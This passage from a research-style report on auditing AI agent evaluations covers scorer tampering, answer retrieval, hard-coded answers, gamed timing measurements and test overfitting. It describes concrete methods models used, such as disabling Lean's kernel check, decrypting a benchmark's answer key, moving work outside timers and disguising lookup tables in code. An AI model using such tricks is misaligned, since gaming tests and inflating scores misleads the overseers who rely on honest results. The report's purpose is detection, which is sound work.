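Planting known tampering in copies of old episodes is faster. If the check catches all 60 planted cases, the team can be 95% confident that it detects more than 95% of that kind of tampering. The test can run automatically whenever someone changes the harness. It does not cover techniques that nobody thought to plant, so the team should still read some unflagged episodes.

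### Tampering without a changed file

A file comparison cannot detect a function that the solution replaces only in memory. Scoring in a separate process usually makes the replacement useless, but not if the agent can send the tampering to that process along with its solution.

Zheng and colleagues found such a case in a task that asked for a proof in Lean, a language in which a small core program, the kernel, checks every proof. The agent submitted a patch that switched off the kernel check and included an invalid proof. The harness applied the patch to a clean copy, rebuilt the project and gave full marks. No protected file had changed, and rescoring gave the same false pass. Blocking that one setting would prevent only this trick, so the harness also has to restrict which settings a submission may control.

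Some harnesses load a saved Python object from the agent's submission, and in some formats, loading the object runs any code stored in the file. The agent can then act inside the scoring environment after its turn has ended. Isolation also doesn't help when a harness counts a crash or timeout as a pass, because the fault is in how the harness scores the result.

Transcripts are a poor substitute for records from the harness. Zheng and colleagues gave an AI model the task, the transcript and the final result, but no record of what entered the scoring program or where the score came from. It classified only 36% of runs correctly. Their full system correctly classified 96% of the runs it judged, though it declined to judge about one in eight.

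A changed file does not prove a false pass. Some of Gomez's agents edited the tests and still gave a correct answer, and in Kim and colleagues' set-up the harness overwrites some test files before scoring, which undoes any edits to them. Rescoring the solution with the original tests in a clean copy helps to separate harmless edits from false passes. If the tests are sound and the solution still passes, the score did not depend on the edit. If the tests are defective, someone has to repair them first or judge the solution directly.

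### Inputs for the ranking

The next table gives the scorer-tampering values used in the ranking. The full-coverage check combines file comparison, harness records and clean rescoring.

| Input | Value | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Prevalence, ordinary harness | 1.2% of episodes | Calculated from Thaman |
| Prevalence, hardened harness | 0.15% of episodes | Calculated from Thaman, assuming tampering keeps its share of exploits |
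| Sensitivity without the check, reasoning visible | 82% | Bercovich and colleagues, AI judge, all kinds of hack |
| Sensitivity without the check, actions only | 44% | Bercovich and colleagues, AI judge, all kinds of hack |
| Sensitivity with the check | 83% | Zheng and colleagues, all kinds of exploit |
| Human time without the check | 30 minutes per episode | Assumption |
| Human time with the check | 5 minutes per flagged episode, none for the rest | Assumption |

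The 1.2% prevalence is Thaman's overall exploit rate of 6.5% multiplied by tampering's 19% share of exploits. Averaging the 13 models' exploit rates gives 4.6% on standard tasks and 9.2% on harder ones, so tampering's prevalence could reasonably be anywhere from 0.9% to 1.7%. Thaman also counts tampering attempts that do not improve the score, so all these figures are too high as estimates of the false-pass rate.

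These figures also average over very different models. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 showed no exploits on the standard tasks, while o3 exploited 11.8% of them, with tampering among its main methods. Newer models do not necessarily cheat less. METR (2026) detected more cheating by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested in the same set-up, although its examples include searches for hidden tests as well as exploits of the environment. Zheng and colleagues found gaming of some kind in 69% of 456 transcripts, but they selected these from more than 31,000 runs, so the figure does not measure how common gaming is.

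The 83% sensitivity comes from a test in which Zheng and colleagues' system flagged 50 of 60 replayed exploits. The system could not decide on eight others, so a team that also reviewed undecided cases might catch up to 97%. Some verdicts required AI auditors, and the tasks were ones where inspecting the files in advance could not show what the agent had done. A simple hash comparison would be better at detecting edited files and worse at detecting changes in memory.

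On these figures, the check is hardly more sensitive than a judge that can read the model's reasoning. Its main advantage is that people read only the flagged episodes. The estimate of five minutes per flag applies when the reviewer receives the changed lines and both scores. If the reviewer has to work out from the transcript whether an edit was innocent, half an hour is more realistic.

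## Finding the answer instead of working it out

An agent that has looked up the answer doesn't need to tamper with the scoring program. Its solution is correct, so it passes every test, even when someone rescores it in a clean copy. To detect this, the auditor has to find out where the solution came from.

### How an answer reaches the agent

Many coding benchmarks use real bugs that a project's developers fixed long ago, so the fix is public. Other tasks have an answer key, hidden tests or a leftover file that reveals the result.

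| Route | What the agent does | Trace in the log |
|---|---|---|
| Repository history | Reads a later change that fixed the bug | A command, often similar to honest debugging |
| The web | Downloads the fix or an answer key | A request to a website |
| Files left in the environment | Opens a file that contains the result | An ordinary file read |
| Hidden tests | Extracts the tests or gets the harness to reveal them | Commands, or code in a submission |
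| Memory from training | Writes a solution it has seen before | None, unless the agent mentions it |

Some transcripts leave little doubt that the model found the answer instead of working it out. In one from Mohl and colleagues, Claude Sonnet 4.6 had to fix a bug in Django, a tool for building websites. It searched the project's history, found the later change that fixed the bug, noted that its own copy lacked the fix, and reproduced it, including the explanatory comments.

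Other shortcuts look like ordinary work. CORE-Bench tests whether agents can reproduce published research, and in one of its tasks GPT-5.4 had to run three scripts and report the labels of two lines in the final plot. It opened the plotting script, read the labels in the code and ran none of the three. An honest agent might well open the same script first, so a reviewer can recognise the shortcut only by noticing that the log contains no command to run the scripts.

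An agent can also look for the answer in the harness itself. METR found that GPT-5.6 Sol hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed information about a task's hidden tests. In another task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

### How often agents look answers up

*Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains* (Jain, June 2026) reports an audit by Cursor of 731 episodes from SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark of real software repairs. The agent was Claude Opus 4.8 at its highest effort setting. An AI auditor read each task and the full transcript, without knowing whether the solution had passed, and judged whether the agent had retrieved a known fix. It judged that 63% of the successful solutions were retrieved. The agent found the fix on the web in 57% of all episodes and in the project's history in 9%.

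In a few episodes, the agent accessed the scoring material directly. One agent found a web page that displayed the hidden tests and the reference solution. Another obtained hidden test files and hard-coded the error message needed to pass them, which counts as both answer retrieval and hard-coding.

Jain doesn't report checking the auditor for errors, but even a fairly high false alarm rate would leave most of the finding intact. If the auditor missed nothing but wrongly flagged 16% of honest successes, the true share would still be 56%.

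In *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, Dan, Da and colleagues (2026) report a similar result on the same 731 tasks. They found that a frontier model copied reference solutions word for word from the code-sharing site GitHub on 351 tasks that it solved, or 48% of all the tasks. Cursor's figures imply about 55%, if the audited episodes had the 87.1% success rate that Jain gives for the model.

Other counts are far lower. When Dan and colleagues ran Claude Opus 5 on their revised version of the benchmark with the network open, the model contacted code-hosting sites in 32 of 642 episodes and downloaded the task's own repository in 25 (3.9%). The model and many of the instructions had changed, so the reason for the difference is unclear.

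A more elaborate case comes from Claude Opus 4.6 on BrowseComp, a benchmark of 1,266 questions whose answers are hard to find on the web. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 saw through an AI test, cracked the encryption* describes Anthropic's March 2026 report of it. After hundreds of failed searches, the model began to suspect that its question came from a benchmark. It worked out which one, found the encrypted answers and the password in public code, and wrote a program to decrypt them. When its web tool could not read the file, it found another copy elsewhere. It recovered the answer key this way on two questions and tried but failed on 16 others, which together make up 1.4% of the benchmark.

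The Decoder also gives rates of 0.87% when several copies of the model worked together and 0.24% when one worked alone. These rates match the counts in Anthropic's system card, which describes the model's tests, but not the 18 attempts. The system card lists 11 unintended solutions when several copies worked together and three when one worked alone. Anthropic's original detection system had missed all three of the latter.

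The same model tried to reward hack much more often on MirrorCode, a benchmark that, according to the research organisation Epoch AI, asks agents to reimplement existing open-source programs. Rogero reports that METR tested Claude Opus 4.6 on an early version and found that it tried to reward hack in about 80% of its runs, using various methods to steal the grading rubric from the testing software. This figure counts attempted hacks, so fewer may have succeeded.

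One model went looking for the answers in 1.4% of cases on one benchmark and about 80% on another, so an auditor cannot safely apply the rate from one set of tasks to another. Prompts matter too. Jain saw more hacking attempts when the instructions told the model to keep working without stopping. *Dissecting model behavior through agent trajectories* (2026) reports that explicit instructions about git, the program that records a project's history, raised the scores of all four Qwen models tested on SWE-bench Pro.

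Retrieval and other cheating can badly distort a result when they occur on the tasks that most affect it. METR estimates a model's time horizon, which is how long people take to do tasks that the model completes half the time. For GPT-5.6 Sol, the estimate was 11.3 hours with cheating counted as failure and more than 270 hours with cheating counted as success. Excluding the attempts that involved cheating gave 71 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 13 to 11,400 hours, because several of the longest tasks then had no data. METR considers none of the three estimates robust.

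### What reviewers catch in the transcript

Mohl and colleagues tested two AI judges on 1,081 transcripts and had people check 333 of them. The judges looked for any sign that the agent had access to the answer.

| Judge | Sensitivity | False alarm rate | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 70% | 16% | 39% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 42% | 5% | 62% |
| A flag from either | 75% | 20% | 37% |

Adding the second judge to GPT-5.4 caught few extra leaks, consistent with the weak results on information leakage in TRACE. Precision would also be much lower in most audits, where leaks are likely to be rarer. These figures imply that roughly 13 to 16% of the transcripts contained a leak. If only 1% did, about 4% of GPT-5.4's flags and 8% of Claude Sonnet 4.6's would be correct.

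The sensitivities may also be too high. The people who checked the transcripts could see the judges' output, which may have swayed them to agree with it, and they may have missed leaks that neither judge flagged. The test also included cases that weren't gaming, because some bug reports described the fix in full and an agent that follows such a report is doing what it was told.

Many of the false alarms came from CVE-Bench, where agents attack vulnerable websites. The judges flagged almost every CVE-Bench transcript because finding off-limits information is the purpose of those tasks. A team that audits one kind of task can probably avoid many such errors by explaining the task's purpose in the judge's prompt.

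Human reviewers cannot count the cheating they miss, so AISI can state only that, to the best of its knowledge, no cheating went uncaught in its published results.

### Searching the logs

A program can search every episode for network requests and for commands that read a project's history. This is especially useful for very long transcripts. Claude Opus 4.6 processed about 30 million tokens on one BrowseComp question. A person would need around 1,500 hours to read that much text, but a program can search it for the benchmark's name in seconds.

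The search produces many false alarms, as Kim and colleagues' rules did. Most of the gaming their judges confirmed involved weakened tests, so the rules were even less precise for answer retrieval. When the search flags something, someone has to check the date of any change the agent read and compare the submission with the known fix.

A filter for network and history access also misses some retrieval. It would not flag the CORE-Bench agent, which only opened a local file. Searching network addresses can also fail, as when a Gemini model in one of Dan and colleagues' episodes disguised a request for a software package as traffic to the server that runs the model. Some agent programs run their web tools outside the agent's sandbox, the isolated environment where it works, so the sandbox's network records would not include those requests. The filter therefore has to check the agent's tool calls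 as well as the network records.

### Closing the route and running the tasks again

A team can prevent retrieval and see how far the scores fall, instead of searching for cases of it. Jain's strict harness replaces the project's history with a single starting version and blocks network access except to a list of sites that supply software packages. The table compares its scores with those from the standard harness.

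| Model | Benchmark | Standard harness | Strict harness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8, highest effort | SWE-bench Pro | 87.1% | 73.0% |
| Composer 2.5 | SWE-bench Pro | 74.7% | 54.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8, highest effort | SWE-bench Multilingual | 91.2% | 82.0% |
| GPT-5.5, extra-high effort | SWE-bench Multilingual | 77.8% | 74.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, highest effort | SWE-bench Multilingual | 76.3% | 76.1% |

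Composer, Cursor's own model, had the largest drop on SWE-bench Pro, so the comparison doesn't look designed to flatter the company. Part of the effect came from old copies of the tasks that still contained later changes. SWE-bench has since removed those changes from its own copies.

When retrieval is blocked, models lose far fewer successes than they had retrieved. By Cursor's figures, Claude Opus 4.8 retrieved about 400 of its 637 successful solutions, but it lost only about 103 successes with the routes closed, or 26% of the retrieved ones. Similarly, Dan and colleagues' model copied 351 solutions from GitHub and still solved 237 of those problems with GitHub blocked, a loss of 32%. Anthropic reran the 11 multi-agent BrowseComp questions without the leaks, and the model still answered eight correctly, a loss of 27%.

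Agents therefore often look up answers they could have produced themselves. The original episodes still count as answer retrieval, because the agent did not do the work the task was meant to measure. A team that estimates prevalence from the drop in score would underestimate it by a factor of three or four.

A rerun also cannot identify individual cases. Dan and colleagues cite SWE-Bench Pro Verified, another repair of the benchmark, by Pujun Zheng and colleagues (not the BenchShield team). With the leaks blocked, 186 of one model's passes became failures and 15 failures became passes. Blocking a leak is unlikely to help an agent, so most of those 15 changes were probably due to chance or repairs to the tasks. Chance presumably caused some of the 186 as well. The net loss of 171 passes is a reasonable estimate of the total effect, but the scores don't show which of the 186 solutions the model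 had looked up.

Rare retrieval is hard to detect this way. Suppose a team reruns 731 tasks and chance alone changes 15 results in each direction. The 95% margin of error on the net change is then about 11 tasks, or 1.5 percentage points. An agent that loses only 30% of its retrieved successes when the route closes could therefore retrieve answers in up to 5% of episodes without a clear drop in score. Claude Opus 4.6's drop of less than one point is thus weak evidence that it never looked up a fix.

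The rerun has to block every route to the answer. The Center for AI Safety's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* describes a version that moves the project's history to a hidden folder and blocks five GitHub addresses. It says these measures may not be comprehensive. An agent may find another copy of the answer, as Claude Opus 4.6 did on BrowseComp. Rogero reports that when the Qwen team blocked certain GitHub actions, agents tried other commands. Dan and colleagues instead let the agent contact only the model's server, which prevented every such request in their tests.

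Closing the network can also cause problems. An honest agent loses access to documentation, which may lower its score for reasons unrelated to gaming. Some agents in Dan and colleagues' study forged software packages that they could no longer download. Their solutions passed in the original sandbox but failed in a clean copy, so a team that closes the network should also rescore solutions in a clean copy.

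### Answers from memory

Blocking the network doesn't remove what a model learned in training. Dan and colleagues acknowledge that the public projects and their fixes predate the models they tested. Some of the 237 copied solutions that still passed without GitHub access may therefore have come from memory, and scores from Jain's strict harness may also reflect remembered fixes.

What a model writes sometimes shows that it recalled the answer. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a case where GPT-5.2's reasoning cited Django's release notes for a parameter the task never mentioned. Without the visible reasoning, a reviewer would have seen only a correct solution.

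It may be unclear whether a behaviour is gaming even when the model openly admits it. In a CVE-Bench task, Claude Opus 4.6 had to break into a web application that protected its login sessions with a secret key, which the developers had written into the public source code. The model wrote that the key was known, used it without looking it up and completed the attack. Mohl and colleagues' two judges and the human grader all rated this a potential violation, the level for ambiguous cases. A real attacker could also know the key, so remembering it may be part of the skill the benchmark measures. But if the benchmark was supposed to test whether the agent could discover the key, the score is misleading.

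A team that has the reference solution can compare it with the submission. If the two closely match and the log contains no lookup, the model may have recalled the solution from training, especially if the comments match too, but short fixes can match by coincidence. Epoch AI screens MirrorCode's programs for memorisation, since models have probably seen the originals in training. Agents reimplemented several programs that passed the screen, so recall is unlikely to explain all their successes. Tasks built from private code should avoid much of the problem, because a model is unlikely to have seen their fixes in training.

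### Inputs for the ranking

The next table covers retrieval that leaves a trace in the log.

| Input | Value | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Prevalence, network open | 3.9% of episodes | Dan and colleagues, downloads of the task's own repository |
| Range of prevalence | 0.24% to 55% of episodes | Anthropic's single-agent BrowseComp count and Jain's audit |
| Sensitivity, AI judge | 70% | Mohl and colleagues, GPT-5.4 |
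| False alarm rate, AI judge | 16% | Mohl and colleagues, GPT-5.4 |
| Human time without a judge | 30 minutes per episode | Assumption |
| Human time with a judge | 10 minutes per flagged episode | Assumption |

The 3.9% comes from counting downloads, so it does not depend on a judge's opinion, but an agent may download a repository without copying the fix. The range is so wide that answer retrieval's rank will depend heavily on the tasks. With the network closed and later changes removed from the history, prevalence should be much lower, and most remaining cases will involve local files or hidden tests. The ten minutes per flag are for checking the date of a change and comparing two pieces of code, which takes longer than looking at an edited test file.

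None of these studies provides a usable estimate of how often agents recall answers from memory. A reviewer who sees only the agent's actions can't detect recall, so the sensitivity is zero. Seeing the agent's reasoning raises the sensitivity above zero, but the examples from OpenAI and CVE-Bench aren't enough to estimate by how much. The ranking therefore lists recall as undetectable by a sampled audit of actions and gives no figure in hours.

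## Hard-coded answers and gamed measurements

A hard-coded answer is visible in the submitted code, unlike an answer recalled from training, but a reader may take anywhere from a minute to an hour to recognise it.

### Stored answers, plain and disguised

Suppose a task asks for a function that counts the prime numbers up to n. The visible tests expect 4 for n = 10, 25 for n = 100 and 168 for n = 1,000. A hard-coded solution needs only a table:

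```python
def count_primes(n):
    answers = {10: 4, 100: 25, 1000: 168}
    return answers.get(n, 0)
```

The function looks up n in the table and returns 0 for any other number. A reader who has the tests at hand will recognise the three answers within a minute. Another version passes the same tests:

```python
def count_primes(n):
    estimate = n / math.log(n)
    correction = {2: -0.34, 3: 3.29, 4: 23.24}
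    return round(estimate + correction.get(len(str(n)), 0))
```

Each correction in the function is the expected answer to one test minus the estimate. The code still looks like mathematics because dividing n by its natural logarithm is a well-known way to estimate the number of primes up to n, and the corrections look like a small adjustment for the number of digits. To notice the problem, a reader has to ask where the three corrections came from or try the function on other inputs.

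A held-out test detects hard-coding equally well in both versions because it doesn't depend on how the code looks. There are 15 primes up to 50, but the first version returns 0 and the second returns 12. The test would miss hard-coding only if it reused a visible input, or if the solution calculated most answers properly and stored the few it would otherwise get wrong.

In *SimHack*, Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026) trained a model on practice problems from the website LeetCode. They showed it some of the tests, and a solution that passed only those tests could still earn the full reward. For a problem about colouring a grid, one solution returned 3, 6 and 580,986 for three particular grid sizes and 0 for all others. Among solutions that passed only the visible tests, clear hard-coding was at first much rarer than ordinary mistakes, but it eventually dominated training.

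### How often agents hard-code

EvilGenie provides the most direct measurements of hard-coding. Gabor and colleagues took its 154 problems from the "hard" category of LiveCodeBench, a collection of programming contest problems. They held out 30% of each problem's tests, up to ten, without telling the agents, and gave each agent ten minutes per problem.

The study used three detectors. The first flagged any solution that passed the visible tests but failed a held-out test. The second flagged edited or deleted test files. The third used AI judges, which read the problem statement and the final code but not the tests or the transcript. People then reviewed the flagged solutions and some that a judge had called heuristic, 27 in total.

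The table shows how often each agent hard-coded answers, with the number of cases that each percentage implies.

| Agent and model | 145 clear problems | Nine ambiguous problems |
|---|---|---|
| Codex, GPT-5 | 0.7% (1) | 44% (4) |
| Claude Code, Claude Sonnet 4 | 2.1% (3) | 33% (3) |
| Gemini CLI, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0% | 22% (2) |

The nine ambiguous problems have defective tests. In some of them, the test accepts only one arbitrarily chosen answer out of several correct ones, so an agent can hardly pass without hard-coding that answer or changing the test. These nine make up 6% of the benchmark but account for nine of the 13 cases of hard-coding.

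*ImpossibleBench*, where the tests require wrong answers, found much less gaming on LiveCodeBench problems, about 0% for GPT-5 and 5% for Claude Sonnet 4. Gabor and colleagues suggest that models may be more willing to hard-code an answer the test rewards when that answer is correct.

A May 2026 revision of the paper adds newer models, all running in the same agent program. Claude Sonnet 3.7 gamed the clear problems far more often than any other model. The rate fell among Anthropic's later reasoning models, and no gaming was detected for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Because the later models solve more of these problems honestly, Gabor and colleagues cannot rule out that the gaming now occurs on harder tasks, so the drop may not mean that these models are less prone to it.

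### What the held-out tests and the judges caught

The published breakdown shows how the 13 hard-coded solutions did on the tests.

| Result | Clear problems | Ambiguous problems |
|---|---|---|
| Passed the visible tests, failed a held-out test | 2 | 5 |
| Passed every test | 0 | 3 |
| Failed a visible test | 2 | 1 |

The held-out tests therefore singled out only seven of the 13. The three solutions that passed every test came from ambiguous problems and may have combined a general method with a few stored answers, as agents often did.

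The three solutions that failed a visible test are more surprising. On the clear problems, Claude Code stored answers to only a small part of the visible tests, and in many cases then attempted a real solution. If the harness gives credit only for passing every test, these solutions scored nothing and were failed attempts at gaming. If it gives partial credit, each stored answer could have raised the score. An audit of only passing episodes would miss all three, even though they show that the agent is willing to hard-code.

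The held-out tests flagged 14 solutions, including the seven hard-coded ones, three heuristic ones and four honest attempts. Three of the honest attempts were too slow, and one missed an unusual case. Each honest attempt failed only one held-out test, so a reviewer could start with the solutions that failed several.

Gabor and colleagues also compared seven language models as judges on the 308 solutions from Codex and Claude Code. GPT-5 caught every known case on the clear problems, missed two on the ambiguous ones, and raised three false alarms. The paper reports 12 known cases, but the hard-coding rates and the judges' flag counts both imply 11, with four on clear problems and seven on ambiguous ones. If there were 11, GPT-5 caught nine, or 82% (95% confidence interval 52% to 95%). Because only four cases were on clear problems, catching all of them is compatible with a true sensitivity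 of about 50% on those problems.

GPT-3.5 Turbo missed all four of those cases, while GPT-4.1 caught all four with no false alarms. A judge therefore has to be reasonably capable, but it doesn't need to be the newest model.

Both of the judge's misses on GPT-5's code involved a problem with a wrong test. The judge did not have the tests, so it may have classified deliberately wrong answers as honest mistakes. An auditor can easily avoid this by giving the judge the visible tests. The misses may also belong under test overfitting, like the special code that GPT-5 wrote for a test that wrongly expected a zero. If so, the judge missed no known hard-coding.

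These figures probably overstate the share of cases the judge catches, because a case became known only if some detector had flagged it. Gabor and colleagues spot-checked some unflagged solutions but left most unread. They think it unlikely that the judge missed many illegitimate solutions that passed every test. That is reasonable for short contest programs, but they expect detection to be harder in large codebases, as it was for the judges in *ImpossibleBench*.

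### How a number improves on paper

Hard-coding makes a wrong program pass, while measurement gaming can make even a program that gives the right answers look faster, smaller or more accurate than it is.

Every measurement involves choices that an agent can exploit. The program in the earlier route-finding example did its work before the clock started. If a harness checks memory use once a second, a program can fill and free memory between checks. If accuracy counts only the questions a system answers, the system can raise its score by skipping the hard ones.

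Most published cases concern speed, particularly that of kernels, which are small programs that run on a graphics chip. A typical harness checks a kernel's output against that of a reference program, then times the kernel over many runs. *KernelBench*, a widely used benchmark, timed only the chip's main stream, or queue of work. *CUDA-L1* (2025) reports that a model in training learned to put its calculations on extra streams, which the timer did not cover. The model also shrank the parameters that set the task's size and stored results to reuse when an input repeated.

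*SOL-ExecBench* (2026) counted such exploits among roughly 4,060 kernels that agents submitted. Automatic checks and an AI review of the code flagged 14.5% of them. Of these, 3.3 percentage points were kernels that replaced the timing functions, which is scorer tampering. The other 11.2 points were measurement gaming:

| Exploit | Share of submissions |
|---|---|
| Calculating with less precision than the task required | 6.4% |
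| Putting work on streams that the timer ignored | 2.5% |
| Storing outputs during the correctness check and replaying them for the timer | 1.6% |
| Other | 0.7% |

The largest group is also the most debatable. A kernel that uses lower-precision numbers really is faster, and its output was close enough to pass the check. It counts as gaming because the task called for full precision, and the agent converted the result back to the full-precision format to pass the check. Without this group, the rate falls to 4.8%.

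### The AI CUDA Engineer

In February 2025 the Japanese company Sakana AI presented the AI CUDA Engineer, which used language models to write and improve kernels. The company reported speed-ups of 10 to 100 times over PyTorch, a standard machine learning tool. According to *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains* (2025), the company had tested these claims itself, and outside analysts then failed to verify them.

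In a statement reproduced in Scrapbox's *AI CUDA Engineer*, the company credits readers such as the Twitter user @main_horse with testing the kernels and finding that the system had cheated. The system had found a memory exploit in the evaluation code that let it avoid the correctness check in a number of cases. Import AI (2025), a newsletter, compared the exploit to marking one's own homework. The company also found exploits in the benchmark's tasks. It apologised, made the harness more robust and promised a revised paper.

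The Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab's *KernelBench v0.1* describes one way a memory exploit can work. The submitted kernel does nothing, but the harness reads its output from memory that still holds the correct answer, so the check passes and the timer records an extremely short runtime.

Outsiders could uncover the Sakana case without reading a transcript, because the kernels were public and anyone could run them to check the speeds the company had reported.

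### Cases from 2026

More recent models use the same kinds of tricks on more complex tasks. Anthropic describes an evaluation from early 2026 in which its model Claude Mythos Preview had to speed up the training of a language model. The program called one function outside the timed part, and Mythos Preview moved all the relevant computation into that function, so the timed part only looked up the result. Anthropic had not seen this trick in these evaluations before. The company checks every transcript automatically, excludes invalid attempts, and has people review every top-scoring attempt.

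*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, November 2026) reports similar behaviour from Claude Fable 5.2. The task, from the benchmark Terminal-Bench 4.0, had known exploitable flaws, and peralice had raised the target score to make it hard to reach. Fable 5.2 did an unusual amount of work outside the timed function and tailored its optimisations to the evaluation data. The result comes from one task in a few days of research that peralice calls very tentative, so it shows that a current model can behave this way but not how often it does.

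An agent can also exploit random variation between measurements. In an example from Anthropic, a user asked Mythos Preview to make a program faster. After finishing, the model ran about 160 more experiments, mostly reruns of identical code, in search of a lucky result. It noted a typical time of about 7.58 microseconds but recorded 7.473 as a new best. The gain is only 1.4% and nothing in the code looks wrong, so the evidence is the long series of identical runs in the log.

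### Why the reviewer has to understand the measurement

A navigation program that spends a minute preparing its map and then answers a million requests saves its users a great deal of time. If people run the program for one request at a time, leaving that preparation out of the timing is gaming, because each user has to wait for it. A reviewer therefore has to know how people will use the program as well as when the timer starts.

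The review rubric in *Omokage* (2026), a study of agents that write kernels, makes a similar distinction. A finding counts as reward hacking only if the kernel gains speed or score from it, for instance by doing less work than it should or doing it outside the timed phases. A mistake that makes the output wrong without such a gain is an ordinary bug. A different algorithm is allowed if it solves the general problem. Where possible, the reviewer tests the suspicion in a copy of the program. To check whether a kernel is reusing stored results, for example, the reviewer calls it twice with different inputs and sees whether the second answer is right.

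Running the code also keeps a reviewer from being misled by the model's description of it. When automatic graders flagged Fable 5.2 on other tasks, peralice skimmed the transcripts and at first blamed bugs in the graders. A closer look showed that the flags were correct, because the model had described its solutions with numbers that differed from those in the code, and the difference changed what the solutions did.

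### Inexpensive warning signs

An implausibly good score is the simplest warning sign, and a program can check every episode for it. METR's methods include searching for abnormally high scores, according to *Reproducing METR's RE-Bench reward hacking results*. In *Agentic Kernel Optimization* (2026), implausibly large speed-ups accompanied several cases of gaming, including kernels that could return stored outputs after the first run and still pass the correctness check.

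However, the size of a speed-up can mislead because it depends on how slow the original program was. Anthropic reports a 399-fold speed-up for Mythos Preview on a kernel task. Human reviewers had validated this result, but a limit of 100 would have flagged it.

The hardware's limits make a better threshold. A kernel that has to read and write 3 gigabytes in total, on a chip that can move 3,000 gigabytes per second, needs at least a thousandth of a second. If the harness measures a tenth of that time, the kernel can't have done the work, regardless of how fast the original was.

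Neither threshold catches modest gaming. An agent that moves 98% of the work outside the timed part makes the program appear 50 times faster, but moving 30% makes it appear only 1.4 times faster, which looks unremarkable. Lowering precision, the most common exploit in *SOL-ExecBench*, can also produce moderate gains.

A second, independent measurement can reveal these smaller cases. If the harness reports that a program's time fell from ten seconds to two, but the whole run still takes 11 seconds, the work has probably moved outside the timed section. *RealisticTritonBench* (2026) applies this check to kernels by running them inside a complete AI system and timing the whole system. Hidden work then either adds to the total time or finishes too late, which makes the output wrong. Returning stored outputs is also unlikely to work, because the data changes over thousands of calls and later calculations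 use the results immediately.

The second measurement has to suit the trick.

| Trick | Check that reveals it |
|---|---|
| Work moved before or after the timed part | Time the whole program |
| Work on streams that the timer ignores | Wait for all streams before stopping the timer |
| Stored outputs | Change the input between calls |
| A kernel that does nothing | Clear the memory before each run |
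| Lower precision | Compare the output with a more exact calculation |
| Lucky measurements | Repeat the measurement and take the median |

A team can build most of these checks into the harness, where they prevent gaming as well as detect it. *CANN Bench* (2026) includes such defences in the benchmark's specification instead of leaving them to a later review. But somebody has to anticipate each trick, and timing the whole program will not detect a loss of precision.

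### Inputs for the ranking

These are the values for hard-coding.

| Input | Value | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Prevalence, sound tests | 0.9% of episodes | Gabor and colleagues, 4 of 435 |
| Prevalence, defective tests | 33% of episodes | Gabor and colleagues, 9 of 27 |
| Sensitivity, AI judge | 82% | Gabor and colleagues, GPT-5, 9 of 11 |
| False alarm rate, AI judge | 1% | Gabor and colleagues, GPT-5 |
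| Sensitivity, held-out tests | 54% | Gabor and colleagues, 7 of 13 |
| False alarm rate, held-out tests | 1.6% | Gabor and colleagues, 7 of 449 |
| Human time without a judge | 10 minutes per episode | Assumption |
| Human time with a judge | 5 minutes per flagged episode | Assumption |

The prevalence on sound tests includes the two solutions that failed a visible test, and is about 0.5% without them. The sensitivities apply to short programs, but for whole software projects the 42 to 65% from *ImpossibleBench* is more realistic. The reading times are shorter than for answer retrieval because the reviewer needs only the problem, the tests and the submitted code. A well-disguised table of hard-coded answers would take longer than ten minutes to review.

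Measurement gaming has much weaker evidence behind its inputs.

| Input | Value | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Prevalence, tasks that reward speed | 11.2% of submissions | *SOL-ExecBench*, without replaced timers |
| Prevalence, lower precision excluded | 4.8% of submissions | *SOL-ExecBench* |
| Sensitivity, reviewer without guidance | 21% | Stand-in from Braz and colleagues' negative-holidays flaw |
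| Sensitivity, reviewer who knows what to look for | 46% | Stand-in from Braz and colleagues' error-log flaw |
| Human time without a check | 30 minutes per episode | Assumption |
| Human time with a check | 15 minutes per flagged episode | Assumption |

The prevalence counts flagged kernels, so it includes any false alarms and omits whatever the checks missed. It applies only to tasks with a measured quantity such as speed. Where the harness records only pass or fail, an agent has little to gain from this form of gaming, so its prevalence should be close to zero.

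The two sensitivities come from people who reviewed code for security flaws, because none of the kernel studies reports how many cases its reviewers or checks missed. The negative-holidays flaw is a fair comparison in one respect, since it also depended on what a number meant. The 15 minutes per flag allow time to rerun the program with a second measurement.

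## Solutions that fit the tests but not the task

Work moved outside the timed period looks suspicious to a reviewer who knows when the timer starts, but an overfitted solution may contain nothing suspicious, because it fails only on inputs that the visible tests leave out.

### Overfitting, bugs, best efforts and weak tests

*SWE-ABS* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) describes a typical case from SWE-bench Verified. The task was to change how Django passes a database password to another program. The password has to be text, so the developers' fix converts it to text first. The test used only the password "secret", which is already text. Twenty-five patches from coding agents left out the conversion and passed, although they would fail if someone stored the password as a number.

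The agent may have forgotten that a password can be a number, which is an honest bug. It may have known that the patch was incomplete and submitted it as a best effort. Or it may have seen that the tests use only text passwords and done only enough to pass them, which is test overfitting. The test suite is weak in each case, regardless of what any agent does.

*Probe to Generate* (2026) measures this weakness using altered versions of the developers' fix instead of an agent's work. It makes small changes to the fix that alter the program's behaviour, and keeps the variants that still pass every test. In another Django task, the tests check one function that makes text safe for a web page but not a second function that depends on it, so a fix can pass while leaving the second function broken.

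The password patches probably did not come from overfitting within the episode, because SWE-bench withholds its tests until the agent has finished. Training could have a similar effect more slowly by rewarding many patches that do just enough to pass. Yu and colleagues suggest this as a reason for shallow fixes but did not test it.

### Whether intent matters to an auditor

An auditor who sees only the code can reasonably ignore intent, because a wrong solution that passes the tests has an unearned score whatever the reason. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) defines reward hacking as the difference between an agent's pass rates on visible and held-out tests, and applies the term even to failures it describes as not deliberate.

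Intent matters because without it every undetected bug would count as gaming. Wu, Feng and colleagues (2026) report in *Patch correctness in automated program repair* that a 2015 study by Smith and colleagues found overfitting in patches written by novice human programmers, who were presumably doing their best. The remedy may also depend on intent. More tests will help an agent that overlooked a case, but an agent that does the least the tests require will do the same with the new tests.

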